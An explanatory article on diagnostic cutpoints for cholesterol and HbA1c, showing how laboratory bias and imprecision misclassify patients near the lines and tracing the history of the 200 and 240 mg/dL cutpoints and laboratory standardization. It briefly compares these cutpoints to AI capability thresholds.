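# Diagnostic cutpoints and laboratory agreement: cholesterol, HbA1c and the parallel with AI capability thresholds

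## What is a diagnostic cutpoint, and why does it depend on laboratories agreeing?

A diagnostic cutpoint is a fixed value of a measurement at which a patient's classification changes. Total cholesterol of 239 milligrams per decilitre of serum (mg/dL) is "borderline high", and 240 is "high". On the HbA1c blood test for diabetes, 6.4% counts as prediabetes and 6.5% as diabetes. Doctors use cutpoints because many of their decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to order the next test or start a drug. A committee can publish a cutpoint once and every clinic can apply it. But the blood goes to thousands of laboratories running many different analysers, and patients are classified consistently only if those laboratories report nearly the same value for the same blood.

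### What the two tests measure

Cholesterol is a fat-like substance that the body needs for cell membranes, steroid hormones and bile acids. High levels in the blood are associated with more coronary heart disease. In 1994 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how well American laboratories measured cholesterol. *Cholesterol Measurement*, the resulting report, explains that cholesterol travels in the blood in particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries 60 to 70% of it and is the main source of the plaque that builds up on artery walls. High-density lipoprotein (HDL), which appears to be protective, carries another 20 to 30%. A total cholesterol test measures the cholesterol in all lipoproteins combined.

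The US National Cholesterol Education Program sorted adults by total cholesterol: below 200 mg/dL was desirable, 200 to 239 borderline high, and 240 or more high. Under its 1993 guidelines, everyone at 240 or above had a fuller fasting analysis of their lipoproteins. People in the borderline band had one only if they had low HDL or at least two other risk factors, such as smoking or high blood pressure. The rest got advice on diet and exercise and a new appointment in a year or two. Treatment then depended on LDL, and drug treatment, once started, could be for life. GAO estimated that 52 million American adults were candidates for a cholesterol-lowering diet, of whom 12.7 million might need drugs.

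The categories now matter less for treatment. Carroll, Fryar and colleagues (2024), in *Total and high-density Lipoprotein Cholesterol in Adults*, still count 240 mg/dL or more as high, which covers 11.3% of US adults, but they note that doctors treat according to a risk score calculated partly from cholesterol values. Under the American guideline of March 2026, doctors can consider LDL-lowering treatment once a patient's estimated ten-year risk reaches 3%, and should consider it from 5%, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*. The guideline also restores LDL goals that depend on risk, as the National Lipid Association's *2026 ACC/AHA/Multisociety Dyslipidemia Guideline Released* (2026) reports. Some cutpoints now apply to a risk score, but a laboratory whose cholesterol readings are too high still raises its patients' scores.

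HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. The share rises with blood glucose. Red cells live for about 120 days, so one sample reflects average glucose over the previous eight to twelve weeks, with the latest weeks counting most. The patient doesn't need to fast. The current criteria, in the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), are 6.5% or more for diabetes and 5.7 to 6.4% for prediabetes. A doctor needs a second abnormal result to diagnose diabetes unless the patient's high glucose is unmistakable.

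Some patients have an HbA1c that misrepresents their glucose even when the laboratory measures it accurately. Anaemia can cause this, and so can a genetic variant carried by 11% of Black Americans, which is associated with a reading about 0.8 percentage points lower in men who have it. Agreement between laboratories cannot correct these errors, so it is necessary for a fair cutpoint but not sufficient.

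### A line drawn across a continuum

Neither cholesterol nor HbA1c has a natural break between health and disease. GAO cites data on 361,000 men screened for a large heart trial. Those in the top tenth for cholesterol, at about 263 mg/dL or more, were four times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as those below 182. Risk rises continuously between those levels, with no jump at 200 or 240. The American Diabetes Association likewise says of HbA1c and glucose that "risk is continuous".

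Diabetes committees have acknowledged that choosing a cutpoint involves some arbitrariness. The International Expert Committee (2009), which recommended HbA1c for diagnosis, quoted the group that had set the American glucose criteria in 1979. That group found no clear division between diabetics and nondiabetics and called its choice of level "an arbitrary decision". It set the cutpoint for fasting glucose at 140 mg/dL. When another committee lowered this to 126 in 1997, a person at 130 moved into the diabetic range with no change in their blood. The HbA1c cutpoint of 6.5% has firmer support, from data on diabetic eye disease, but American experts put the lower limit of the "high-risk" band at 5.7% and Japanese experts put it at 5.6%. A Japanese cohort study, *Haemoglobin A1c cut-off point to identify a high risk group*, accepts that some arbitrariness in setting this lower limit is unavoidable.

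Confusing 238 with 242 matters little for one patient, because the line is a convention and the risk is almost the same at both values. A steady laboratory error matters more because it moves the line for every patient. If every result comes out 10% too high, the laboratory starts labelling patients "high" at a true value of about 218 mg/dL (240 divided by 1.10), a cutpoint that no committee chose. Such a shift can affect many people, since the average American adult in the early 1990s had a total cholesterol of about 205.

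### Bias, imprecision and the terms built on them

GAO illustrates the difference between precision and accuracy with an imaginary sample whose true value is 200 mg/dL. An analyser measures it ten times and reads 220 mg/dL every time. The readings are perfectly precise because they are identical, but they are all 10% too high.

That steady error is *bias*, the systematic difference between the values a laboratory or method reports and the reference value:

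bias (%) = 100 × (average result − reference value) ÷ reference value

*Imprecision* is the random scatter of repeated results. Suppose a second analyser measures the same sample five times and gives 188, 212, 194, 206 and 200 mg/dL. The average is 200, so there is no bias, but any single result may be off by 12. Chemists express the scatter as the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Here the standard deviation is 9.5 mg/dL and the CV is 4.7%.

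*Total error* combines the two in a single limit. The cholesterol program wanted laboratories, by 1992, to keep bias within 3% and CV within 3%. When results scatter in the usual bell shape, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their average, so the program's limit was

3% + 1.96 × 3% = 8.9%

A sample at 200 mg/dL should therefore come back between 182.2 and 217.8. A single limit is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory's error comes from bias or random variation. A laboratory with no bias and a CV of 4.5% meets the limit, and so does one with a bias of 5% and a CV of 1.9%. If both test a sample at 230 mg/dL, the first will usually call it borderline and the second will usually call it high. For a cutpoint, the separate 3% limit on bias is the more useful part of the goal.

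All of this assumes a known right answer, which comes from an accepted procedure called a *reference method*. For cholesterol, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a chemical method that was too slow and laborious for routine work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had an even more exacting "definitive" method. The CDC's results ran about 1.5% higher, so even the "true" value depends partly on an agreement about which method to use. A sample that measured 200 by the definitive method would measure 203 by the CDC's.

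*Standardization* means adjusting methods so that their results agree with a common reference. It does not require identical machines, which would have been impractical because the American market had 166 systems for measuring total cholesterol, from 45 manufacturers, in April 1994. A laboratory or manufacturer could split blood samples with a reference laboratory and compare the results. To earn a certificate, it had to show a bias within 3% at both cutpoints, 200 and 240 mg/dL.

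A *proficiency survey* checks *between-laboratory agreement*, meaning how closely different laboratories' results for the same sample match. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with a target value. The College of American Pathologists ran the best-known American survey, with 12,000 subscribers. Under federal rules, a cholesterol result was acceptable if it was within 10% of the target. GAO's imaginary analyser, which read 220 when the correct value was 200, would have been exactly at that limit.

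### One patient, two laboratories

The biases in real laboratories were large enough to matter. The College and the CDC compared 37 combinations of analyser and reagent with the reference method. GAO lists the results, which range from 6.3% too high to 5.6% too low. The table applies those two extremes to four patients and leaves out random scatter, so each laboratory would get the same result each time it repeated a patient's test.

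| Reference value (mg/dL) | Laboratory reading 6.3% high | Laboratory reading 5.6% low |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 181, desirable | 160, desirable |
| 205 | 218, borderline high | 194, desirable |
| 230 | 244, high | 217, borderline high |
| 300 | 319, high | 283, high |

The first laboratory's result sends the patient at 230 for a fasting lipoprotein analysis, perhaps the first step towards years of treatment. With the second laboratory's result, and no other risk factors, the same patient gets only a leaflet on diet. Both laboratories classify the patients at 170 and 300 the same way. They disagree on everyone whose reference value is between about 188 and 212 or between about 226 and 254, and the average American adult of the time was in the lower of those ranges.

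The same thing can happen with HbA1c, where the label is the name of a disease. Suppose the reference value is 6.4%. A laboratory that reads 3% high reports 6.6%, which is in the diabetes range, and one that reads 3% low reports 6.2%, which is in the prediabetes range.

Repeating a test at the same laboratory does not correct that laboratory's bias. The cholesterol program advised doctors to average two measurements and to add a third if the first two differed by 30 mg/dL or more. Averaging reduces only random scatter, lowering a CV of 3% to 2.1% with two results and to 1.5% with four. The second HbA1c test that a diagnosis requires does not correct bias either if the same laboratory runs it, and in the example each laboratory would confirm its own first result.

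Laboratory bias matters even though a patient's own cholesterol varies more than the laboratory does. Total cholesterol fluctuates from day to day with an average CV of 6.1%. When GAO added this to the laboratory goal, a person at 240 could expect a single result anywhere from 201 to 279. A bias of a few per cent is small by comparison, but it pushes all the laboratory's patients in one direction for as long as it lasts, whereas the body's fluctuations go both ways and average out over several visits. HbA1c varies within a person by only about 2% from day to day, so a 3% bias can be the largest error in the result.

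Glucose measurement, the older basis for diagnosing diabetes, was no more reliable. The International Expert Committee cited an analysis in which 41% of the instruments had a significant bias that could misclassify 12% of patients.

### Following one patient over time

Bias does much less harm when a doctor only wants to know whether a patient is getting better. If a patient's cholesterol falls from 250 to 225 mg/dL and the laboratory reads 10% high each time, the reports show 275 and then 247.5. Both pairs of numbers show a fall of 10%, so the doctor rightly concludes that the treatment is working. But the second report still puts the patient in the "high" category, even though the reference value of 225 is well within the borderline range.

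Imprecision matters more in monitoring, because the difference between two results includes the random error of both. With a CV of 3%, two results on identical blood can differ by about 8% from laboratory error alone (1.96 × √2 × 3%). Including the patient's own variation raises the figure to about 19%. In the 1993 guidelines, the milder of the two diets was expected to lower men's total cholesterol by 5 to 7%. One test before the diet and one after could not reliably detect a change that small.

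The bias also has to stay constant. If the patient in the table with a reference value of 230 switches from the first laboratory to the second, the reported cholesterol drops 11%, from 244 to 217, even though the blood hasn't changed. A new analyser in the same laboratory can have the same effect. Monitoring also becomes classification again when a doctor compares each result with a fixed treatment goal.

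HbA1c entered clinical practice in the 1980s as a way to monitor people who already had diabetes, and became a diagnostic test only decades later. The World Health Organization's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011) accepted the 6.5% cutpoint on condition that laboratories used standardized methods under strict quality assurance, which it judged many countries could not yet do. It called consistency between laboratories within a country "axiomatic".

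American rules for small devices that measure HbA1c in the clinic still distinguish monitoring from diagnosis. Even clinics exempt from most laboratory regulation may use suitably cleared devices for monitoring. For screening and diagnosis, the American Diabetes Association says that clinics should use only devices the Food and Drug Administration has approved for diagnosis, and only in certified laboratories with trained staff and proficiency testing three times a year.

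Thresholds for AI models raise the same question. If a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities reach a set level, will every organisation that tests the model agree on whether it has reached that level?

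## How do laboratory errors turn into wrong classifications near a cutpoint?

A patient whose reference HbA1c is 6.3% is below the diabetes cutpoint of 6.5%, but a laboratory may still report a value of 6.5% or more. A formula gives the chance of this misclassification from the laboratory's bias and imprecision. The same formula shows which errors a second test will correct.

### The chance that one result crosses the line

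Call the patient's reference value T and the cutpoint C. If a laboratory has a proportional bias b, its results for this patient average T(1 + b). Single results scatter around that average in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of CV × T(1 + b). The chance that a result comes out at or above the cutpoint is then

1 − Φ( (C − T(1 + b)) ÷ (CV × T(1 + b)) )

The expression C − T(1 + b) is the distance from the laboratory's average result up to the cutpoint. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the distance in standard deviations. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is a standard spreadsheet function that gives the share of a bell curve below that number. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the share of results at or above the cutpoint. Bias and CV go into the formula as fractions, so 3% becomes 0.03. Both are percentages of the reading, so a 3% bias on an HbA1c of 6.3% adds about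 0.19 percentage points.

Here is the calculation for a patient at 6.3%, with a cutpoint of 6.5% and a CV of 2.5%:

| | No bias | Bias of +3% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's average result | 6.300% | 6.489% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| Distance to the cutpoint, in standard deviations | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Chance of a result of 6.5% or more | 10% | 47% |

In the biased laboratory, a patient at 6.31% (6.5 divided by 1.03) has an even chance of a result in the diabetes range, because the average result for that patient is 6.5%. In the unbiased laboratory, a patient has that even chance at 6.5%, the committee's cutpoint. With no bias and a CV of 2.5%, the chance of a result in the diabetes range rises from 5% for a patient at 6.24% to 95% for one at 6.78%. A smaller CV would narrow that range around 6.5%, whereas a bias would shift the whole range up or down.

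The calculation leaves out rounding and the patient's own biological variation. If the laboratory reports to one decimal place, a reading of 6.45% becomes 6.5%, and the two chances rise from 10% and 47% to 17% and 59%. A day-to-day variation of 1.8% in the patient's HbA1c, without rounding, would make them 15% and 48%. The formula also assumes constant bias, which is roughly true over a week and less so over a year. With those caveats, anyone can try other values. Loh, Markus and Lim, in *Impact of analytical imprecision and bias on patient classification*, used simple Excel sheets to work through combinations of CV and bias at fixed limits.

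### Repeating the test

A diagnosis of diabetes usually needs two abnormal results. If the random errors in the two tests are independent, the chance that both read 6.5% or more is the square of the chance for one test. For the patient at 6.3%, a second test in the same unbiased laboratory cuts the risk of a false diagnosis from 10% to about 1%. In the laboratory that reads 3% high, a second test cuts the risk only from 47% to 22%.

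Sending the second sample to a different, unbiased laboratory would lower the chance that both results are wrong to about 5% (47% × 10%). A second laboratory with the same model of analyser, however, may well have the same bias. Errors can also be shared within one laboratory, for example if it runs both samples on the same faulty calibration. In either case the errors are not independent, so both results will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

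Requiring two abnormal results also misses more people who do have diabetes. If a patient's true HbA1c is 6.6%, an unbiased laboratory gets a result in the diabetes range 73% of the time with a single test, but on both of two tests only 53% of the time. If the laboratory reads 3% low, those figures fall to 27% and 7%.

Averaging several results avoids this trade-off, and it makes classification more accurate if the laboratory is unbiased. The standard deviation of an average of n results is the standard deviation of a single result divided by √n, while the bias stays the same. The next table gives the chance that a patient with a true HbA1c of 6.4%, at the top of the prediabetes range, gets an average in the diabetes range. The CV is again 2.5%.

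| Results averaged | No bias | Bias of +3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 71% |
| 2 | 19% | 79% |
| 4 | 11% | 87% |
| 10 | 2% | 96% |

In the right-hand column, extra testing makes the wrong label more likely. The biased laboratory's average approaches 6.59%, so averaging enough results will classify this patient as diabetic almost every time. A doctor who sees ten results that agree cannot tell from them that all ten are too high.

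### How many people are near enough to be moved

If a laboratory has no scatter but reads high by a fraction b, it misclassifies everyone whose reference value is between C/(1 + b) and the cutpoint C, and nobody else. With an HbA1c cutpoint of 6.5%, a laboratory that reads 3% high misclassifies people from 6.31% up to 6.5%, and one that reads 3% low misses people from 6.5% up to 6.70%. The harm from a given bias therefore depends on how many people have values in the affected range.

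Klee (1995), in *Analytic Performance Goals Based on Direct Effect of Analytic Bias*, gives an example from calcium testing at the Mayo Clinic. High blood calcium can be a sign of a tumour in the parathyroid glands. With a limit of 10.2 mg/dL, 99% of patients with such a tumour and 2% of healthy people test at or above the limit. If the laboratory starts reading 0.3 mg/dL too high, a bias of about 3%, the share of healthy people over the limit rises to 8%, while the share of tumours found rises by less than one percentage point. Doctors test about 300 people for each case they identify, so the bias raises the number of healthy people sent for further investigation from about 6 to about 24 per case. Klee reports that specialists often notice the sudden increase in high results before the laboratory's quality control detects the shift.

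Klee used this to set limits on bias. A laboratory takes 20 successive batches of about 1,000 results, from a time when it has no known bias, and measures how much the share of patients over the cutpoint varies from batch to batch. A bias is tolerable if it changes that share by no more than one standard deviation of this ordinary variation. For calcium, the largest tolerable bias was 0.08 mg/dL, less than 1% of the reading, which the systems of the time could not achieve.

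The cutpoints for cholesterol and HbA1c define the categories themselves, whereas a calcium result is only evidence of a disease that the patient either has or doesn't have. Petersen (2015), in *Performance criteria based on true and false classification and clinical outcomes*, distinguishes diagnosis by such "sharp decision limits" from the classical comparison between a healthy group and a diseased one. Laboratory errors misclassify the most people when a sharp limit runs through the middle of the population, where results are most concentrated.

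The cholesterol cutpoints fall in such a place. In 2012 the College of American Pathologists (CAP) published a table showing how many people different combinations of error would put in the wrong cholesterol category. The table used the 1979 distribution of total cholesterol in the American population and cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL.

| Total error (bias + 2 × CV) | People misclassified if the error is all bias | People misclassified if bias and CV are equal |
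|---|---|---|
| 9% | 34% | 13% (3% of each) |
| 6% | 22% | 9% (2% of each) |
| 3% | 11% | 4% (1% of each) |

If all of the 9% error is upward bias, it misclassifies everyone with cholesterol from about 183 to 200 mg/dL or from about 220 to 240. A third of American adults were in those two ranges, which is why the misclassification figure is as high as 34%.

In CAP's figures, the percentage of people misclassified is about 3.7 times the average size of the percentage error, ignoring its sign. This rule of thumb comes within a percentage point of every figure in the table. An error moves a person across a cutpoint if it is larger than the person's distance from the cutpoint, so the share misclassified is proportional to the average size of the error as long as people are spread fairly evenly around the cutpoints. A bias of 9% gives an average error of 9%, and 9 × 3.7 is about 33, against CAP's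 34. A bias of 3% with a CV of 3% gives an average error of 3.5%, and 3.5 × 3.7 is about 13.

The rule also explains why adding scatter to a biased test causes so few extra misclassifications. With a bias of 3% and no scatter, the laboratory misclassifies 11% of people, and adding a CV of 3% raises the figure only to 13%. The scatter pushes some results further from the reference value but pulls others back towards it. A laboratory with both errors would gain more by eliminating the bias, which would lower the figure from 13% to about 9%, than by eliminating the scatter, which would lower it to 11%.

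CAP called a bias of 3% with a CV of 3% typical of most cholesterol tests. A test with these errors met the national goals but still put about one person in eight in the wrong category. The worst of the small desk-top analysers in GAO's review misclassified nearly half of its venous blood samples.

### What a single limit on total error conceals

Two laboratories in the table have the same total error of 9%, but one misclassifies more than twice as many people as the other. Total error is meant to be a limit that nearly all single results stay within, so its formula counts scatter double (2 × CV) to allow for unusually large errors. The number of people misclassified depends instead on the typical error, to which scatter contributes less than 1 × CV.

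A laboratory with a lower total error can even misclassify more people. A laboratory with a bias of 3% and no scatter has a total error of 3% and misclassifies 11% of people. A laboratory with a bias of 2% and a CV of 2% has twice the total error but misclassifies 9%. CAP proposed voluntary grades that called a total error under 3% "excellent", 3 to 6% "good" and 6 to 9% "acceptable". These grades put the first laboratory on the border of "excellent" and the second on the border between "good" and "acceptable". CAP pointed out that an assay with a total error of 6% could misclassify from 9% to 22% of people, depending on the mix of bias and scatter. Most of the cholesterol assays in its survey were "good", and none was "excellent".

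Westgard, Carey and Wold introduced total error, which combines bias and imprecision, in 1974 because a clinical laboratory normally measures each sample only once (Oosterhuis, 2017, *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*). If a survey sample has a target of 200 and the laboratory reports 212, nobody can tell from that one result how much of the 12 is bias, so it is sensible to grade the result against a limit on the sum. Over several weeks, though, the laboratory collects enough results on its control samples to estimate the two errors separately, and they have to be corrected in different ways.

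HbA1c has the same problem. Oosterhuis, Bayat and Armbruster note in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory* that HbA1c has separate goals for bias (2%) and CV (3%), but that CAP graded laboratories in its HbA1c surveys against a single limit of 6%. A very precise laboratory that read 5% high would pass such a survey nearly every time, while diagnosing diabetes at true values as low as 6.19%.

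Another objection is to a widely used formula for the total error a laboratory is allowed. The formula adds the largest bias that would be acceptable with no scatter to the largest scatter that would be acceptable with no bias. Oosterhuis argues that this has no theoretical basis, because each maximum assumes the other error is zero. A laboratory with both the maximum bias and the maximum scatter will have more results outside the intended limits than the formula predicts.

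Bias and scatter are less distinct than the formulas suggest. A faulty calibration that lasts a day biases every result that day, but over a year of recalibrations such errors look like random variation. Oosterhuis and colleagues describe the same effect when a large organisation sends a patient's samples to whichever of its laboratories is free. Each laboratory has its own fixed bias, but the differences look random across the patient's results. Averaging results from several laboratories can cancel some of these biases, but a patient tested only once gets a result that still carries the bias of the laboratory that produced it.

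### Adding the patient's own variation

So far the patient's true level has stayed still. Real cholesterol levels don't, and GAO's range of 201 to 279 mg/dL for a person at 240 comes from combining the body's average variation of 6.1% with the laboratory goals:

3% + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²) = 16.3%

The first term, 3%, is the allowance for bias. The terms under the square root are the laboratory's CV and the patient's biological variation. Independent sources of scatter are squared before they are added, so the larger one dominates, and here that is the biological variation. Even an analyser with no scatter would narrow the range only to about 204 to 276.

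Averaging two tests divides the square-root part by √2, which narrows GAO's range to 210 to 270. By the same formula, four tests would narrow it to 217 to 263. No number of tests would narrow it beyond 233 to 247, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias allowance. The tests also have to be on separate days. Measuring one tube of blood twice reduces the laboratory's scatter but not the patient's, so the range would still be 202 to 278.

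GAO cites a small study of day-to-day variation in which 20 people had their cholesterol tested every week for four weeks. Eight of them moved into or out of a risk category, and two moved from "desirable" to "high". GAO describes a check for such cases, in which a patient has a third test if the difference between two results, divided by their mean, is more than 0.16. Results of 240 and 200 give 0.18, so that patient would have a third test. The check detects only scatter, because a proportional bias changes the difference and the mean by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

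Some biological variation is also systematic. GAO reports that people's total cholesterol averages 2.5% higher in winter than in summer, so two tests in the same January share that shift. In one large study, blood from a finger prick gave readings about 7% higher than blood from a vein on the same analyser, although other studies found different results. For someone near a cutpoint, a systematic effect like these works the same way as a laboratory bias.

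Caudill, Cooper and colleagues (1998), in *Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines*, judged the laboratory goals good enough even after taking account of bias, scatter, quality control and biological variation together. They concluded that laboratories which met the goals and ran at least four control samples with each batch would classify patients correctly with a probability above 90%. This seems to conflict with CAP's 13%, especially as CAP's table doesn't include biological variation. The main difference is that Caudill and colleagues counted an error only when a patient who belonged in the desirable range got a high-risk result, or the reverse, so they did not count a desirable patient who got a borderline result.

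By the formula, the error rate depends heavily on which definition is used. If a person at 199 mg/dL has the usual 6.1% biological variation and is tested by a laboratory with a 3% upward bias and a 3% CV, a single result has a 64% chance of being 200 or more, but less than a 1% chance of being 240 or more. The narrower definition counts only the mistakes most likely to lead to needless drugs or false reassurance. But it leaves out the borderline patient who goes for a fasting analysis only because the result was "high", which was a real difference in care under the 1993 guidelines.

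### Glucose tests and HbA1c in the same people

HbA1c varies much less within a person than glucose does, so it should classify patients more consistently. Chai, Ma and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes*, using data from Singapore's 2010 national health survey. The 3,326 adults in their data had no previous diagnosis of diabetes, and each had taken three tests: fasting glucose, glucose two hours after a sugary drink (the oral glucose tolerance test) and HbA1c.

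The researchers treated each survey result as the person's true value and simulated 10,000 new results around it. The simulation included biological variation (5.7% for fasting glucose, 16.7% for the tolerance test and 1.8% for HbA1c) and laboratory imprecision, with a CV of 2.5% for glucose and either 3.5% or the 2% that better methods could reach for HbA1c. They then repeated the simulation with biases typical of the differences between laboratories, from 6% low to 7% high for glucose and from 3% low to 2.5% high for HbA1c. The table gives results under the American Diabetes Association's criteria.

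| Test | Diabetes found, no bias | Diabetes found, laboratory reads low | Prediabetes called diabetes, no bias | Prediabetes called diabetes, laboratory reads high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 89.5% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 12.6% |
| Glucose tolerance test | 83.1% | 76.1% | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| HbA1c, CV 3.5% | 87.1% | 75.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| HbA1c, CV 2% | 89.7% | 74.9% | 2.2% | 6.8% |

Without bias, fasting glucose and the more precise HbA1c method perform about equally well, and the tolerance test is the least reliable of the three. Chai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 70% of people diagnosed by the tolerance test were still in the diabetes range when retested three weeks later. Bias has relatively little effect on that test because its results already vary so much for other reasons.

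For HbA1c, better precision helps only when there is no downward bias. Cutting the CV from 3.5% to 2% raises the share of diabetes found from 87.1% to 89.7%, but when the laboratory reads 3% low, both methods find about 75%. A 3% bias in HbA1c causes about as many missed diagnoses as a 6% bias in fasting glucose because HbA1c values are packed more closely together. Their standard deviation in the survey was about 12% of the average, against 22% for fasting glucose, so a small percentage shift moves more people's results across the cutpoint.

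More people have values near the lower cutpoint than the upper one. The average HbA1c in the survey was 5.8%, just above the 5.7% at which prediabetes begins. Even with the more precise method, a laboratory whose results ran 2.5% too high gave a prediabetes result to a third of people with normal values. A narrow category also makes errors more likely. The American prediabetes band, from 5.7 to 6.4%, is about three times as wide as the combined biological and laboratory variation, while a second band the study tried, from 6.0 to 6.4%, is less than twice as wide as that variation. With the less precise method, people with prediabetes were classified correctly 60% of the time using the narrower band, compared with 74% using the American band.

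Chai and colleagues also simulated repeat testing, but only without bias. With the less precise HbA1c method, averaging two results raised the share of diabetes cases found from 87% to 92%, and averaging a third added nothing. The study treated survey results as true values, although they already contained some error. That makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it affects the biased and unbiased runs alike.

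Scatter leaves the total number of diabetes results roughly unchanged only if similar numbers of people are just above and just below the cutpoint. Klee's argument that scatter does little harm overall, because results pushed too high offset those pushed too low, depends on this condition. In Singapore, about eight people had an HbA1c in the prediabetes range for every one in the diabetes range, so more people could cross upwards than downwards. For every 100 people whose true value was in the diabetes range, an unbiased laboratory with a CV of 2% would give about 108 people a diabetes result on a single test, and one with a CV of 3.5% would give about 120. Bias changed the count much more. With a CV of 2%, a laboratory reading 2.5% high would put about 150 people in the diabetes range, and one reading 3% low would put fewer than 80 there.

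## Were laboratories ready for the 200 and 240 mg/dL cholesterol cutpoints?

Laboratories were only partly ready. A federal panel released the cholesterol cutpoints in October 1987, and three months later another panel of the same program reported that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists". Large laboratories agreed with one another far better than they had a generation earlier, but about half the methods in use still appeared to be more than 3% off. There was much less evidence about the small analysers in doctors' offices and at health fairs.

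### Where 200 and 240 came from

In 1984 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) brought experts together to consider whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease. They had new results from the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for 7.4 years. Among the men taking cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, 7% had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, compared with 8.6% of those on a placebo. That is a relative reduction of 19%, or about one event fewer for every 60 men treated. According to GAO, the trial was a major reason the experts concluded that lowering high cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease. Their statement appeared as *Consensus conference. Lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease* (1985), and NIH began the National Cholesterol Education Program the same year.

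The men in the trial started with an average cholesterol of 280 mg/dL, so the results could not show where to set the cutpoints and offered little direct evidence about treating someone at 245. The panel that wrote the guideline relied largely on population studies, which showed no natural dividing line either. *Cholesterol and risk of coronary heart disease and mortality in men* (1988), a review of the long-running Framingham heart study, describes the risk as "continuous, graded, and strong" and puts ideal values at roughly 130 to 190 mg/dL. By that standard, some people in the "desirable" category had cholesterol above the ideal range. The cutpoints are round numbers in American units, but in millimoles per litre, which many other countries use, they are 5.17 and 6.21.

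A cutpoint also determines how many people need attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Cholesterol Treatment Guide Issued* reported the panel's estimates that about a quarter of Americans aged 20 to 74 had high cholesterol and that at least 40 million people needed further evaluation or possible treatment. The panel applied one standard to everyone aged 20 or over, whereas doctors had previously adjusted for age. DeWitt Goodman, the Columbia University professor who chaired the panel, predicted "a major change" in medical practice. The panel believed that many doctors had held back from treating cholesterol for lack of practical guidance.

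The published guideline, *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988), gave that guidance by specifying a next step for each category. Treatment began with diet, and doctors were to consider drugs only if LDL cholesterol was still above a set level after six months of intensive dieting.

A national cutpoint requires laboratories to measure cholesterol on the same scale. The laboratories in the population studies did so by matching their results to the CDC's reference method, according to CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol* (1994). A cutpoint of 240 mg/dL therefore meant 240 as measured by that method. Laboratories that tested ordinary patients did not have to use that scale.

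### Agreement before the cutpoints

GAO lists how much cholesterol results varied between laboratories from 1949 to 1990. The right-hand column of the table converts each figure into the chance that a randomly chosen laboratory would correctly label a patient at 220 mg/dL, the middle of the borderline band. The conversion assumes that the laboratories' results form a bell curve centred on the reference value.

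| Year | Variation between laboratories (CV) | Chance of "borderline high" for a patient at 220 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% | 30% |
| 1969 | 18.5% | 38% |
| 1980 | 11.1% | 59% |
| 1983 | 6.4% | 84% |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 86% |
| 1990 | 5.5 to 7.2% | 79 to 90% |

If the cutpoints had existed in 1949, this patient's label would have been close to random, with a 30% chance of "borderline high" and a 35% chance each of "desirable" and "high". By 1983 most laboratories would have chosen the right label. The large improvement in agreement came before the cutpoints were introduced, and variation between laboratories then stayed at around 6%.

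A patient at 220 mg/dL is also the easiest borderline case to classify, because both cutpoints are 20 mg/dL away. For a patient at 205 mg/dL, close to the American average, about 35% of laboratories in 1986 would have reported a "desirable" value.

Retesting at the same laboratory would not have solved this, because more of the variation came from bias than from scatter. In 1985, a typical laboratory's repeated results had a CV of 3.5%. The variation between laboratories in 1986 was 6.2%. Since independent sources of variation add as squares, the laboratories' biases must have had a standard deviation of about 5.1% (√(6.2² − 3.5²)). If the biases followed a bell curve, fewer than half the laboratories were within 3% of the average.

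The figures for individual methods are similar. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) groups laboratories in the 1985 survey by method. In 15 of the 30 groups, the average result differed from the average for all methods by more than 3%, and 28 groups had a CV above 3%.

The National Cholesterol Education Program had a Laboratory Standardization Panel to examine problems with cholesterol measurement. In *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories* (1988), the panel reported "considerable inaccuracy." The report is dated January 1988, the same month a medical journal printed the treatment guideline. Newspapers had already criticized cholesterol testing in 1987, so the weakness was publicly known when the cutpoints came out.

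### Accuracy goals built around the cutpoints

In 1988 the laboratory panel set an interim goal that a single cholesterol result should be within 14.2% of the true value. In its second report, in 1990, the panel tightened the goal to 8.9% starting in 1992, with bias and CV each within 3%. For a patient whose true value was 220 mg/dL, the interim limit allowed results from 189 to 251, which included parts of all three categories. The 1992 limit allowed results from 200.5 to 239.5, almost exactly the borderline band.

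That fit may be partly luck. *ADLM guidance document on the measurement and reporting of lipids and lipoproteins* (Cao, Donato and colleagues, 2024) says that the experts behind the program's goals considered what laboratories could achieve as well as what doctors needed. The 1990 report also recommended that laboratories use only systems linked to the national reference system, run control samples, take part in outside surveys and compare results with other laboratories.

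The certification test shows the influence of the cutpoints more plainly. The CDC opened a network of reference laboratories in 1989, and CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) describes how an ordinary laboratory could earn a certificate from it:

- The laboratory collects fresh blood from at least six patients, two with cholesterol between 100 and 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240.
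- It measures every sample twice on each of three days and sends in the results, along with frozen portions of the same samples.
- Only then does the reference laboratory measure the frozen portions with the reference method.
- The network fits a straight line to the pairs of results and reads off the bias at exactly 200 and 240 mg/dL. Each must be within 3%.

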